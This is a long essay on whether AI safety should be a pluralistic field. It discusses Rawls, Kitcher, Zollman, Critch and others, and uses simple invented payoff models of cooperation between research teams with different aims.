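Some agreements last only while neither side is strong enough to break them. The philosopher John Rawls called such an agreement a modus vivendi, and took his example from the wars of religion in Europe. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century both believed that a ruler should uphold the true religion. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win, and either side would have stopped once it became the stronger one.

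An overlapping consensus is different because each side supports the arrangement for its own moral reasons. A believer may support religious freedom because they think faith is worthless if the state compels it, while an atheist may support it because they think people have a right to make up their own minds. Since neither supports it merely as a bargain, neither has a reason to abandon it after winning an election. Rawls proposed this as the way citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies could support the same principles of justice over generations.

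The difference would show in AI policy if the balance of power changed. Suppose a group worried about extinction and a civil rights group together persuade a legislature to require outside audits that test for both loss of control and discrimination. If the first group accepted the discrimination tests only to gain votes, it will stop supporting them when it no longer needs those votes. But if it believes, for its own reasons, that people exposed to a risk are entitled to have it independently checked, it will defend the tests even when it no longer needs the civil rights group's help.

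Sunstein's judges need to share only a result in the dismissed worker's case and a narrow reason for it. An overlapping consensus demands more, because Rawls's citizens must share principles and keep honouring them even when they could get their way without doing so. Outsiders cannot easily tell such a consensus from a truce until somebody gains the power to break the arrangement. Rawls thought a truce could also become a consensus, as people who had at first only put up with an arrangement saw it work, learned to trust each other and came to value it.

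### When a new case arises

Critics can object that such agreements will fail the first time a case comes up that no one foresaw. People will then look to the reason for the agreed rule, and those who accepted it for different reasons may extend it in different directions.

The shutdown team and the hiring team both supported the law that makes companies admit outside auditors before they release a product, but they would disagree about a company that builds a powerful AI system and uses it only in its own laboratories. The shutdown team would want auditors to inspect the system, because a system can escape control without ever being on sale. The hiring team would rather the auditors spent their time on products, because it sees no risk to job applicants from an internal system. Each team's position follows from its reason for supporting the law.

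But a shared goal would not guarantee agreement here. Two people who both want to prevent extinction might disagree about audits of internal systems. One might welcome them, while the other might oppose them because audits make a laboratory look respectable and therefore harder to close. So the critic would have to show that groups with mixed goals fall out over new cases more often or more badly than groups with one goal. None of the writers discussed here compares the two.

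The modest reasons that people share also apply to some new cases. The judges who protected the factory worker would probably agree about a nurse who reports a dangerous ward. Both AI teams may accept that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its systems are safe. That reason applies to internal systems too, but it doesn't determine how many hours the auditors should spend on them.

For questions like that, the partners can agree in advance on who decides. The legislature could let a regulator extend the law to new kinds of system and set a date to review it. The losing team would then have some reason to accept the decision, since it may win the next one. The partners can also write down the facts their support depends on, which would reduce the brittleness that Stix and Maas describe.

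A detailed record is the best protection when groups rely on boundary objects. Grinnell wanted specimens and notes that scientists could use long after his death, and the collectors could not know what those scientists would ask. A full record of the AI teams' tests might likewise help answer questions that neither team has thought of yet. But if the form has no place for a new kind of failure, somebody needs the authority to change it.

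An overlapping consensus gives the most guidance because its principle applies beyond the original case. If the two teams agree that people exposed to a risk are entitled to an independent check, they only need to decide whether the internal system exposes anyone to risk. They may still disagree about that, but it is largely a question of fact.

The objection remains strong where the technology changes quickly. Partners who face a new kind of system every few months may spend much of their time renegotiating, and any of those negotiations could end the partnership. Even then, an agreement that fails on a new case may have done good in earlier ones. The audit law would still cover products on sale while the teams argued about internal systems.

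### Why a field might prefer pluralism

People with different aims can cooperate, but this doesn't prove that the field should avoid a single, narrow aim. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives three reasons why the field should not define itself by existential risk.

One argument against defining AI safety around existential risk is that the definition may exclude people who want to make AI safe but have other concerns. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that the focus on existential risk is closely linked to particular movements, including effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with the resources available, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to future people. An engineer who works on making software reliable may share neither outlook and conclude that the field is not for them.

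Members of the public who hear about AI safety only in connection with human extinction may also fail to recognise that an unreliable medical program is a safety problem. The third reason is that people who don't believe predictions of extinction may oppose safety measures they would otherwise have accepted. A legislator who thinks extinction is science fiction might vote against an audit law that would also have caught faulty hiring software.

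Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call for a pluralistic conception of AI safety that includes the motives and perspectives already in the field. They expect it to bring in more people, more funding and fresh thinking about existential risk, which they say remains important. They support their case with a review of published papers, which found work on many kinds of risk. The review is evidence of what researchers do, but it doesn't test the three drawbacks, which they call potential. Those are predictions about how engineers, the public and legislators will react to a definition.

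A broad definition could also provoke resistance. A legislator who fears uncontrollable AI but regards work on bias as political might reject a bill because it covers both. The British government dropped bias from the focus of its AI Security Institute, which shows that a broad remit can lose political support. Which definition provokes more resistance probably depends on the audience.

Kasirzadeh, writing alone, adds that a pluralistic view makes laws easier to write. Lawmakers can target failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligent AI is coming. Societies may never agree on the probability of extinction, but they can agree that financial models should resist manipulation and that autonomous vehicles should obey speed limits. These are incompletely theorized agreements, although Kasirzadeh does not use that term.

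Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that repairs to present systems will not work on superintelligent ones, and replies that engineers have always improved safety step by step. Early aircraft inspections, for example, developed into today's strict requirements over decades of learning from failures. But this process requires someone to survive each failure and learn from it. People who fear extinction think the worst AI failure would leave no survivors, and the history of aviation cannot show whether they are right.

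#### Who sets the terms

A field can tolerate many aims and still let one group make the important decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson raised this problem in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), in the months before the British summit of 2023. They observed that large companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on advanced models. Decisions like these were setting the field's priorities, and Lazar and Nelson thought that its mainly technical agenda could not answer the critical questions.

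Advocates of a sociotechnical approach argue that no group of experts, and certainly not technologists alone, should decide which risks count, which harms matter and whose values a safe system should follow. If engineers build a hiring program that does exactly what the employer wants, they have solved a technical problem, but the applicants had no say in what it should do.

This adds a condition that the accounts of cooperation can easily miss, because a shared rule may suit both sides and still reflect the wishes of the side that drafted it. Berkeley's trappers could refuse to sell to the museum, but they had no part in deciding what it was for. Lazar and Nelson, however, hold that "only a sociotechnical approach" can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, so they welcome many participants but not every view of how to do the work. They would have to persuade a researcher who thinks the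 hardest problems are mathematical.

### A broad church with separate teams

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Some of its strongest critics were researchers who also wanted to reduce the risks of AI. They said the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harm the industry was already doing.

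Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2023) that people have turned this quarrel into a false choice between two camps. Thorin Bristow is an independent researcher, Luke Thorburn works at King's College London and Diana Acosta-Navas works at Loyola University Chicago. The AIES conference published an extended abstract of the paper in 2024.

Bristow and colleagues capitalise "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes. In these stereotypes, people in Ethics care about present social harms and think the causes are social, while people in Alignment care about extinction and think the problem is technical. Bristow and colleagues accept that the stereotypes reflect real differences. People closer to Alignment tend to think that uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible, while people closer to Ethics tend to think it very unlikely.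 The first group leans towards seeking the greatest good of the greatest number, including future generations, and the second towards helping those who are worst off now. The two groups also come from different academic disciplines, and their members often haven't met.

Yet neither group trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and both want impact assessments and worry that design flaws will be hard to fix later. They support many of the same policies. Many people fit neither stereotype, and people also disagree about open-source models, the concentration of power in AI companies and how much anyone can steer the technology.

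Bristow and colleagues accept that some of the grievances are more than misunderstandings. They say that talk of existential risk benefits companies whether or not the risk is real, because it makes their products seem powerful and can distract regulators from copyright or surveillance. To address the charge that Alignment rests on objectionable ideologies, they borrow Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of it. A critic can reject one conception of AI safety, for example one that gives superhuman AI a grand role in human history, without rejecting the concept. The critic can then argue for a better conception, which is more useful to everyone than condemning the whole field.

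Bristow and colleagues fear that researchers will sort themselves into hostile blocs, as happened in the politics of climate change and COVID-19. Political scientists associate such sorting with destructive conflict, partly because it leaves fewer people who share some views with each side. Bristow and colleagues make five proposals to prevent it.

- Institutions should cover the full range of concerns, and can give different teams or departments responsibility for different ones.
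- People from different groups should work together in "broad church" collaborations. Examples include open letters in support of restrictions on deepfakes made without consent, and of legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems.
- Researchers should test disputed claims where they can, for instance whether the two camps really compete for money and attention.
- People should say so publicly when they agree with the other side. Bristow and colleagues call such a person a "surprising validator".
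- Developers and governments should, where appropriate, give the public a say, for example through assemblies that discuss how AI ought to behave.

The proposal to test claims deserves more weight than it gets. Bristow and colleagues say that the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of the root disagreements, and that it contributes to later disputes about urgency and money. Better evidence about AI systems might settle that disagreement, but a common definition of the goal would not.

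Other parts of the argument have weaker support. Bristow and colleagues believe that most people in the field would support a shared vision if it came with reasonable concessions, but they give no figures. They withheld some references to protect individuals, including those for critics who reject bridge-building, so readers cannot easily check how strong that opposition is. The research on sorting comes mainly from the politics of whole societies. It may apply less to a research community, which is much smaller and whose members may read each other's work even when they dislike each other.

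Their acceptance of separate teams conflicts with the advice of Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want AI companies to stop keeping "ethics" and "safety" apart. A middle course would be to follow the museum's partners, who did most of their work separately and pooled only what they needed to keep the information consistent. A company could put the hiring team and the shutdown team in different departments and have both use the same form for reporting failures. It would also have to protect both budgets, because each team could easily be cut on its own, as the trust and safety teams were in 2023.

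## Simple models of cooperation between groups with different aims

Building a common form or tool takes effort that each team could have spent on its own research, so a team might refuse to help even if it agrees with the others about aims. An example with invented numbers shows what cooperation requires in this case.

### A project that both teams can use

Suppose that the hiring team and the shutdown team each have 10 units of effort, where a unit might be a month of one researcher's time. Each team has a favourite project, and a unit spent on it is worth 3 to that team and 0 to the other. The teams could also build shared testing tools, such as software that runs an AI system thousands of times on slightly different inputs and records the results. The tools need 12 units, 6 from each team, and are useless until finished. Once they are finished, each team gets a value of r for each of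 the 12 units, including the 6 from the other team.

A team that works alone gets 10 × 3 = 30. A team that cooperates gets 12r from the tools and spends its remaining 4 units on its favourite project, which adds 12. A team does better by cooperating when 12r + 12 is greater than 30, which means r is greater than 1.5. Cooperation can therefore be the better choice even if a unit of work on the tools is worth much less to a team than a unit of its own research, because the other team supplies half the work.

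If r is 2, the teams face these results:

| | Shutdown team contributes | Shutdown team works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring team contributes | 36 each | Hiring team 12, shutdown team 30 |
| Hiring team works alone | Hiring team 30, shutdown team 12 | 30 each |

When both teams contribute, a team that withdrew would reduce its payoff from 36 to 30. When both work alone, a team that started contributing by itself would reduce its payoff from 30 to 12. Both outcomes are stable, since neither team gains by changing course on its own. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each team wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to do the same.

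The hiring team does better on average by contributing only if the chance that the shutdown team also contributes is above 75%. If the hiring team contributes, it gets 12 from its remaining units, plus another 24 if the shutdown team contributes too. If it doesn't contribute, it gets 30 for certain. For other values of r, the chance must be above 1.5/r, so the hiring team needs less trust when the tools are more useful.

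A common goal would not remove the problem. Suppose each team cared equally about both teams' results and tried to maximise the total, which is 72 if both contribute, 60 if both work alone and 42 if only one contributes. Each team would still do better to work alone if the other did, so both could remain stuck there. The shared goal would make cooperation easier, because each team would now contribute if it thought the other's chance of doing so was above 37.5%. But a funder who pays only after both teams have committed their staff can assure each team that the other will contribute, without changing either team's goal.

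The tools may also be worth more to one team than to the other. If r is 2 for the hiring team and 1.4 for the shutdown team, splitting the work equally leaves the shutdown team with 28.8, less than it would have alone, so it will refuse. If the hiring team supplies 7 units and the shutdown team 5, they get 33 and 31.8, and both do better than they would alone. The teams have to agree on these terms, which they can do by bargaining, much as Berkeley's museum did with its trappers.

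The result depends on the assumption that half-built tools are useless. If the tools were useful in proportion to the work done, with r at 2 for both teams, each unit of work that the hiring team contributed would bring it 2, while a unit of its own research would bring it 3. If it left the tools to the shutdown team, it would get 42 instead of 36. But if the shutdown team reasoned the same way, both would get 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each team does better by not contributing, whatever the other does. Assurance no longer helps, because a team that is certain of its partner's contribution still gains by withholding its own. The teams would need an enforced agreement. A common goal would also solve the problem here, since a team that cared equally about both results would value each unit of work on the tools at 4, compared with 3 for its own research.

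### A budget and a single score

Now suppose the two teams have one budget of 10 units to split between their favourite projects. If the hiring team receives x units, its payoff is 3x and the shutdown team's is 3(10 − x). Trust doesn't help here, because the payoffs always add up to 30 and any change in the split that benefits one team costs the other the same amount.

It doesn't help much either if one team places a little value on the other's project. If the hiring team valued the shutdown project at 1 per unit instead of 0, it would still want the whole budget, though it would lose less from each unit it gave up. Adopting the Safety Conception wouldn't settle how to split the budget, because it doesn't specify how to weigh different harms against each other. The teams can still agree on a procedure, such as equal shares or a decision by an outside panel, and accept the result.

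Aims also matter when someone combines different harms into one number. A safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing AI systems, might rate each system from 0 to 1 on how well it avoids catastrophe and how well it avoids present harm, then take a weighted average of the two ratings. If catastrophe has weight w, system 1 might score 0.4 + 0.5w and system 2 might score 0.9 − 0.4w.

| | Avoiding catastrophe | Avoiding present harm | Overall, w = 0.5 | Overall, w = 0.6 |
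|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| System 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The two systems tie when w is 5/9, or about 0.56. System 2 looks safer at lower weights and system 1 at higher ones, so moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 reverses the ranking. Public health officials choose weights in a similar way when they combine early death and illness into disability-adjusted life years.

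The choice of scale can have the same effect as the choice of weight. Suppose the testers regraded present harm more leniently, so that the gap between the systems on that measure shrank from 0.5 to 0.25. System 1 would then rank first at any weight above about 0.38, including equal weights, although neither system had changed.

Publishing the two ratings separately avoids this quarrel while each user can choose its own system. A company that wants software to sort job applications can look mainly at present harm, and a laboratory that wants an AI system to run experiments unsupervised can look mainly at catastrophe. The quarrel returns when one decision binds everybody, for instance when a government can license only one of the systems. Setting minimum standards doesn't avoid it, because the choice of minimums determines which system passes. If a system must score at least 0.5 on both measures,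 only system 2 passes. If it must score at least 0.6 on catastrophe and 0.4 on present harm, only system 1 does.

### Prize-seekers and truth-seekers

In these examples each team already knows which project it prefers. Philosophers of science have asked how researchers should divide themselves among rival approaches when nobody knows which will work. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who all want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the X-ray method gives a single chemist the better chance, so every chemist chooses it. But in Kitcher's story only model-building could have found the structure, so the chemists have not found it.

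Each chemist made a reasonable choice, but the community would have done better to divide its efforts. In one version of Kitcher's calculation of how to divide them, a method with n workers succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Each new worker adds less than the one before, so moving some workers to the weaker method can raise the community's overall chance of success.

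As an invented example, suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.1 for both. Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, which keeps the algebra simple because their chances add up. If everyone uses X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of success. If 53 use X-rays and 47 build models, which is the best division, the chance is about 79%.

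Kitcher then imagines a neighbouring country whose chemists are "ruthless egoists" who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. Everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. A chemist who switches to model-building alone has a chance of nearly 3%, so some will switch. They stop when neither method offers a newcomer better odds, with about 63 chemists using X-rays and 37 building models. The community's chance of success is again about 79%, although nobody was trying to improve it.

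Selfish motives don't always work so well. If a method is nearly hopeless until enough people work on it, nobody gains by being the first to switch, so a large community of prize-seekers can get stuck on one method too. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors could help, because a director who changes methods takes a whole group along. Perseverance, national loyalty and devotion to a political cause can also keep people working on a neglected approach.

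An AI safety field could benefit in the same way from people who join it for different reasons. If everyone working on control of AI systems chose the method that looked best this year, a researcher who chose another out of ambition or stubbornness might help the field. This supports tolerating mixed motivations, but people with mixed motivations can still share a goal. Kitcher's general description of the problem allows each scientist to want the community to reach a different goal. For the calculations, Kitcher assumes that they all want the same thing, remarking that the problem "only becomes more complicated" otherwise. The prize-seekers are useful because the prize goes to whoever solves the community's problem. A prize for the most downloaded chatbot would also attract ambitious people, but it might not make chatbots any safer.

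### Disagreement that lasts long enough

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied differences in belief rather than motive. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with the example of doctors who have an old drug with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate they don't know. Each doctor prescribes whichever drug seems better, sees how the patients do, hears some colleagues' results and revises their belief about the new drug. In Zollman's simulations, the old drug works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%.

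Zollman compared groups in which doctors hear everyone's results with groups in which each doctor hears from only two neighbours. The well-connected groups reached agreement faster but more often settled on the worse drug. After an unlucky run of results with the new drug, everyone could give it up, and then nobody collected the evidence that would have corrected the mistake. In the sparsely connected groups, some doctors never heard about the unlucky run and kept prescribing the new drug until its advantage became clear.

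Zollman concluded that a research community needs diversity of opinion for a time. This diversity can arise because doctors begin with strong convictions or because they hear little from each other. If both conditions hold, the disagreement can last so long that the group never settles on the better drug. Research on stomach ulcers illustrates the danger of agreeing too early. Scientists abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, then returned to it decades later and discovered the bacterium responsible. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) have re-examined the usual account of why scientists abandoned the idea.

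The advantage of hearing less depended heavily on the model's settings. Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran the model with other numbers, simulating each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten doctors who each treat 1,000 patients per round, the sparse group's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups also gained little from hearing less. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the sparse group chose the better drug in every run, compared with 99.12% of runs for the fully connected group, but it took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

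Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that limited communication helps only when a small community, scarce data or nearly equal options make the problem hard. Even then, they see better remedies than ignoring good data, such as having some researchers keep testing the less popular option or demanding more evidence before the field drops a theory. In all the models they discuss, communities needed temporary diversity. They add that nobody knows which real communities resemble which model, so the results mainly suggest what to look for.

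The disagreement in Zollman's model is about a fact, and enough evidence would end it. The hiring team and the shutdown team might have that kind of disagreement about whether a testing method works. But if they disagree about how much present injustice matters compared with the survival of future generations, further tests of AI systems may never resolve it. A field devoted only to preventing extinction could also have all the diversity that Kitcher and Zollman recommend, since its members could disagree about methods and join for different reasons. Kitcher's and Zollman's models therefore give little support to pluralism about aims.

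### Researchers with different standards

Michelini and Osorio (2025) address the question more directly in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* They know of no earlier formal model in which scientists differ in their values and aims. In most of their simulations, 30 scientists each work on an approach made up of ten two-option design choices. At every step, each scientist alters one choice and keeps the change if the approach scores higher by that scientist's own standards. The scientists then look at approaches that others have shared and adopt any they like better. Michelini and Osorio vary how often the scientists' standards conflict, and measure success by how highly the scientists rate their own final approaches.

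The scientists with different standards ended up more satisfied than those with identical ones only when they were all in contact with each other and shared what they had just tried as well as what they had adopted. A moderate amount of conflict was then enough, with standards differing on about 30% of the features that scientists score. The benefit came from approaches that were useless to the person who found them but valuable to somebody else. For instance, the shutdown team might discard a way of rewording instructions after finding that it has no effect on whether a system shuts down, while the hiring team might find that the same rewording exposes bias.

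When contact was sparse and scientists shared only what they had adopted, such finds got lost and the advantage disappeared. Even with full sharing, scientists with the same standards did much better for roughly the first 30 to 40 of the 150 steps. A step doesn't correspond to any length of time, but people who think dangerous AI is only a few years away have a reason to care about early results.

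The measure of success matters even more. When Michelini and Osorio treated one scientist's standards as correct and judged everybody by them, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and on average they did worse as diversity increased. Someone who thinks preventing extinction is what ultimately matters would judge the whole field by that standard, and could take this result as a case for a narrow field. A pluralist would say that each group's work should count by its own legitimate standards, and could point to the other result. Much of their disagreement is about which measure to use, which can't be settled by the simulations.

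Michelini and Osorio warn that their model is highly idealised. In it, scientists always understand each other, and every standard in the community is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), philosophers have generally kept such models abstract, while sociologists of science have tended to combine theirs with empirical studies.

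Full sharing would also be hard to achieve. Writing up a failed approach takes time and mostly benefits others, so each team may prefer to read about the other's failures without publishing its own. Michelini and Osorio compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. They suggest rewarding researchers for what they contribute to other people's successes, which would give the shutdown team a reason to publish the rewording it had no use for.

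## Arguments that a wide or vague term does damage

The simulated scientists in Michelini and Osorio's model always understand each other, even though they have different standards, but people who say they work on "AI safety" may not. Some writers think the label itself does harm, either because it means different things to different people (it is vague) or because it covers many kinds of harm, perhaps more than one field can handle (it is wide). A term can be wide without being vague. The Safety Conception, for example, covers every harm from AI systems, but everyone who adopts it means the same thing by it.

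### Alliances that depend on a misunderstanding

Critch's argument about vagueness began with the word "consciousness". Between 2008 and 2018, Critch talked informally with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI, machine learning or mathematics, about what they meant by it, usually for one to three hours each. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), Critch describes asking people whether they were conscious and how they could tell. They nearly always answered that they could just sense it. Critch then asked them to attend to what they were sensing and describe its parts in enough detail that a programmer could in principle check whether another mind had it too. People who offered a synonym such as "awareness" had to try again, often several times.

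The post lists 17 meanings of "consciousness" from about thirty conversations that Critch remembers. Some people meant the mind's ability to examine itself. Others meant pleasure and pain, being awake, or the sense of where one's limbs are. One person meant the sense of orientation that goes away when you're dizzy. No more than about three people gave any one answer. When Critch told them what others had answered, over 80% seemed surprised. Yet nearly all considered consciousness valuable, whatever they meant by it.

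Critch concludes that people learn to use the word "consciousness" for whichever inner experience they value for its own sake, and can then all agree that conscious beings deserve protection. Suppose that ten people care about self-examination, ten about pleasure and pain, and ten about being awake. A campaign to protect beings that feel pain would attract ten supporters, while a campaign to protect "conscious beings" could attract all thirty, provided that nobody asks which beings those are. Critch calls such a group a conflationary alliance. It would shrink if somebody cleared up the confusion about what the word means.

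Members therefore have a reason to leave the word undefined. If the thirty campaigners settled on pleasure and pain, twenty of them would find they had been working for something they care less about. Some members may discourage definitions on purpose, but the word can stay vague without anyone planning it, because groups that insist on a definition tend to break up and the groups that last are mostly those that don't ask for one. Vagueness can also help someone win an argument. In one of Critch's imagined conversations, a woman eating a pork chop hears that pigs are conscious. She keeps eating and replies that scientists don't agree on what consciousness is and that she believes only humans have it.

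The interviews are weak evidence. Critch took few notes, reports the answers from memory and admits to probably remembering repeated answers better than unusual ones. The method may also have created some of the variety in the answers, because people who gave an ordinary synonym had to replace it with a mechanism. In a comment on the post, Matthew Barnett was surprised that nobody had meant what it feels like to experience the world in the first person, and wondered whether Critch had translated such answers into something more concrete. Another reader thought many of the answers were compatible. A third, who selected the post for wider attention on the forum, found the idea of a conflationary alliance helpful but said the post did not argue especially well that one exists around consciousness.

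#### Whether "safety" is such a word

Critch suggests that "safety", "alignment", "fairness" and "justice" may be conflated in the same way, but does not argue the point and did not interview anyone about these words. The introduction to Critch's series *Conflationary Alliances* describes a continual tension in such groups between working out what the word means and keeping everyone convinced that they are on the same team.

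In AI policy, the hiring team and the shutdown team might both sign a letter asking the government to "make AI safe", each assuming that the other shares its goal. If the government then founded an institute that studied only the most powerful future systems, the hiring team would discover that it had used its influence to support another team's programme, although nobody had lied to it.

An incompletely theorized agreement would not have misled the hiring team in this way. Sunstein's judges know that they hold different theories of justice, and they deliberately leave those theories out of their judgment about a particular worker. Members of a conflationary alliance believe they agree about the goal, when they may share only a word. One way to distinguish the two kinds of agreement is to have everyone state their reasons. The judges would still sign, since each theory supports the worker,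 but the two teams might withdraw their letter.

Critch says that big-tent politics, pluralism and Rawls's overlapping consensus all tend to build conflationary alliances, although they need not. Critch tries to build on a conflated word only when willing to acknowledge its different meanings and take each one seriously. On that condition, Critch can consistently recommend "AI safety" as a principle for alliances. Critch also sometimes replaces the word, asking people whose conversation is stuck on consciousness to talk about "intrinsically valued cognition" or "formidable intelligence" instead. The two teams could likewise ask for tests of discrimination and tests of resistance to shutdown, which would make their letter clumsier but let each team know what it was signing.

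Outsiders can't easily tell whether a real coalition depends on a misunderstanding. At the British summit in November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of AI. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" between three analyses of the problem underlay much of the discussion. At one end were people who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. If participants argued about this in the same rooms, they presumably knew that they disagreed. The declaration therefore looks more like a vague agreement than a conflationary alliance. Stix and Maas warned against such agreements, in which partners knowingly settle for a principle that commits them to little. Members of the public who saw only the signatures could still have mistaken the declaration for agreement about the danger.

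### How "safety" spread

Fearnley and Habli are concerned with the term's breadth and how it developed. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who proposed in 2016 that concepts related to harm gradually expand. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant deliberate, repeated attacks by children on someone less powerful. The word later came to include single or unintended acts, and acts against people of equal or greater power. Haslam calls this spread to milder cases vertical creep. The word also came to include shunning, online intimidation and the behaviour of adults at work, and he calls this spread to new kinds of case horizontal creep.

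To show that the concept of safety has crept, Fearnley and Habli take a baseline from safety science, the discipline concerned with preventing harm from systems such as aircraft and power stations. Its dominant definition of safety, like Habli's, is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. This covers harm to human health, property and the environment, and typical examples are deaths, fractures, burns and severe psychological trauma. They choose this baseline because many writers treat AI safety as an extension of safety science, because international standards such as IEC 61508 use the definition, and because specialists broadly agree on what it means.

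Compared with this baseline, "AI safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, the harm that unfair social structures do to whole communities. In a 2023 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, asked the government for an expansive definition that covered accidents, misuse, damage to social and political institutions, and harms earlier in the supply chain, such as poor labour practices. The report's examples of accidents included a self-driving car crash and discrimination by a hiring algorithm.

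The term has also spread horizontally to existential risk. On Fearnley and Habli's account, extinction and bias are both recent additions to the field, although people who favour a narrow field usually describe only bias that way. A traditional safety engineer might have placed both the hiring team and the shutdown team at the edge of the subject or outside it.

The vertical spread concerns mental harm. Safety engineers already considered trauma and the risk that crowded displays would overload pilots' attention. Researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence on a chatbot, and some want safety benchmarks to cover offensive language. Fearnley and Habli attribute part of this change to concern for vulnerable users, for whom effects that most people would find mild can be serious.

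They think the word drifted because AI systems changed. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules in one setting, which limited the harm they could do. A chatbot can hold personal conversations with huge numbers of people, so researchers need words for new harms.

#### Benefits and costs

Fearnley and Habli say that one benefit of creep is a fuller assessment of risk. Assessors who consider many kinds of harm may notice how those harms interact. For instance, a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing poisons might also stop it from helping a parent whose child has swallowed one.

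They also expect better safety cases, the structured arguments that Habli recommends. While everyone assumes that "safe" means "won't injure anybody", developers have little reason to spell it out. Once the word can mean many things, they have to state which harms their argument covers, how far they have reduced each one, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. A wide term would then lead to more precise statements, whereas Critch expects people to avoid precision to stay united. Which happens probably depends on whether a regulator or customer can refuse a vague answer. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge that most of the literature on safety cases still deals with physical harm.

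One reported cost of a wide or vague term is factions within the field. Some critics object to including systemic injustice in AI safety, while others dislike the links between work on existential risk and effective altruism or longtermism. Unclear boundaries can also make it harder to assign responsibility. If unfair software is a matter for safety, ethics and governance, each group may leave it to the others. A vague term may also make it easier for companies to present general improvements in their models as progress on safety, which critics call safetywashing.

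It is uncertain how far the word caused the factions. Groups competing for the same grants and ministers' attention might have quarrelled even under separate names. Fearnley and Habli claim only that creep partly explains some of these trends, and they decline to say whether it has been good or bad overall. They think calling everything a safety issue could make the concept useless in practice, while a definition confined to traditional engineering could miss serious harm. They ask researchers and policymakers to state which conception they are using.

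#### Whether the baseline is fair

"Creep" suggests that a term has spread beyond its proper meaning, so which harms look like additions depends on where the account starts. Albergotti starts with the small group that used "AI safety" for catastrophic risk, and adds that people who studied bias or surveillance saw themselves until recently as working in entirely separate fields. Nelson starts with academic research on safe algorithms and with technology companies' trust and safety teams, which built on that research.

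| Starting point | Human extinction | Biased hiring software | Milder mental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli describe it | Added later | Added later | Added later |
| The small group that Albergotti describes | The original subject | Added later | Added later |
| The research and company teams that Nelson describes | A focus on future systems narrows the subject | Included from the start | Included from the start |

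Fearnley and Habli accept that safety science has other definitions of safety, and they explain in a footnote that they are tracking both change over time and the difference between safety in general and AI safety. But if people who feared superintelligence never used the engineers' definition, the difference between the two fields does not show that their use of the word crept away from it. Most of the evidence is recent quotations, which show how wide the term is now better than how it became so. Researchers could test the claim more directly by counting how often papers apply "safety" to each kind of harm each year.

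Existential risk is also an odd example of a new kind of harm, because a machine that killed everyone would damage human health. Fearnley and Habli point out that the risk includes more than death, such as the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. On their baseline, extinction is arguably an old harm on an enormous scale, and only the permanent loss of human control is new in kind. The baseline also divides research on bias, since it would count a diagnostic program that overlooks heart disease in women, which harms health, but not the hiring program, which harms careers.

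The baseline is still useful to an engineer who wants to know what existing standards leave out, but it cannot be used to decide who has the better claim to the phrase "AI safety".

### The overload objection

A wide term can also produce a list of harms too long to act on. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, said the Bletchley Declaration stretched "safety" beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb to include human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a ‘historic moment or largely symbolic* (2024), he called this "a highly unstructured list of concerns" and added that somebody still has to translate the declaration's values into effective regulation.

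Fearnley and Habli quote the remark about values as an example of resistance to the wider meaning, but Tasioulas's full comment is more ambivalent. He hopes the wide wording was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive. He also suggests that "safety" may have been an attempt to find a politically neutral idea that different factions could gather around.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, commenting on the same page, complained that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and was ignoring years of research on the risks of existing systems. Tasioulas and Mittelstadt could both be right, since Tasioulas was describing the text that governments signed and Mittelstadt the subjects the summit concentrated on. The hosts chose a narrow agenda despite the wide wording, which may have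 made that choice less visible.

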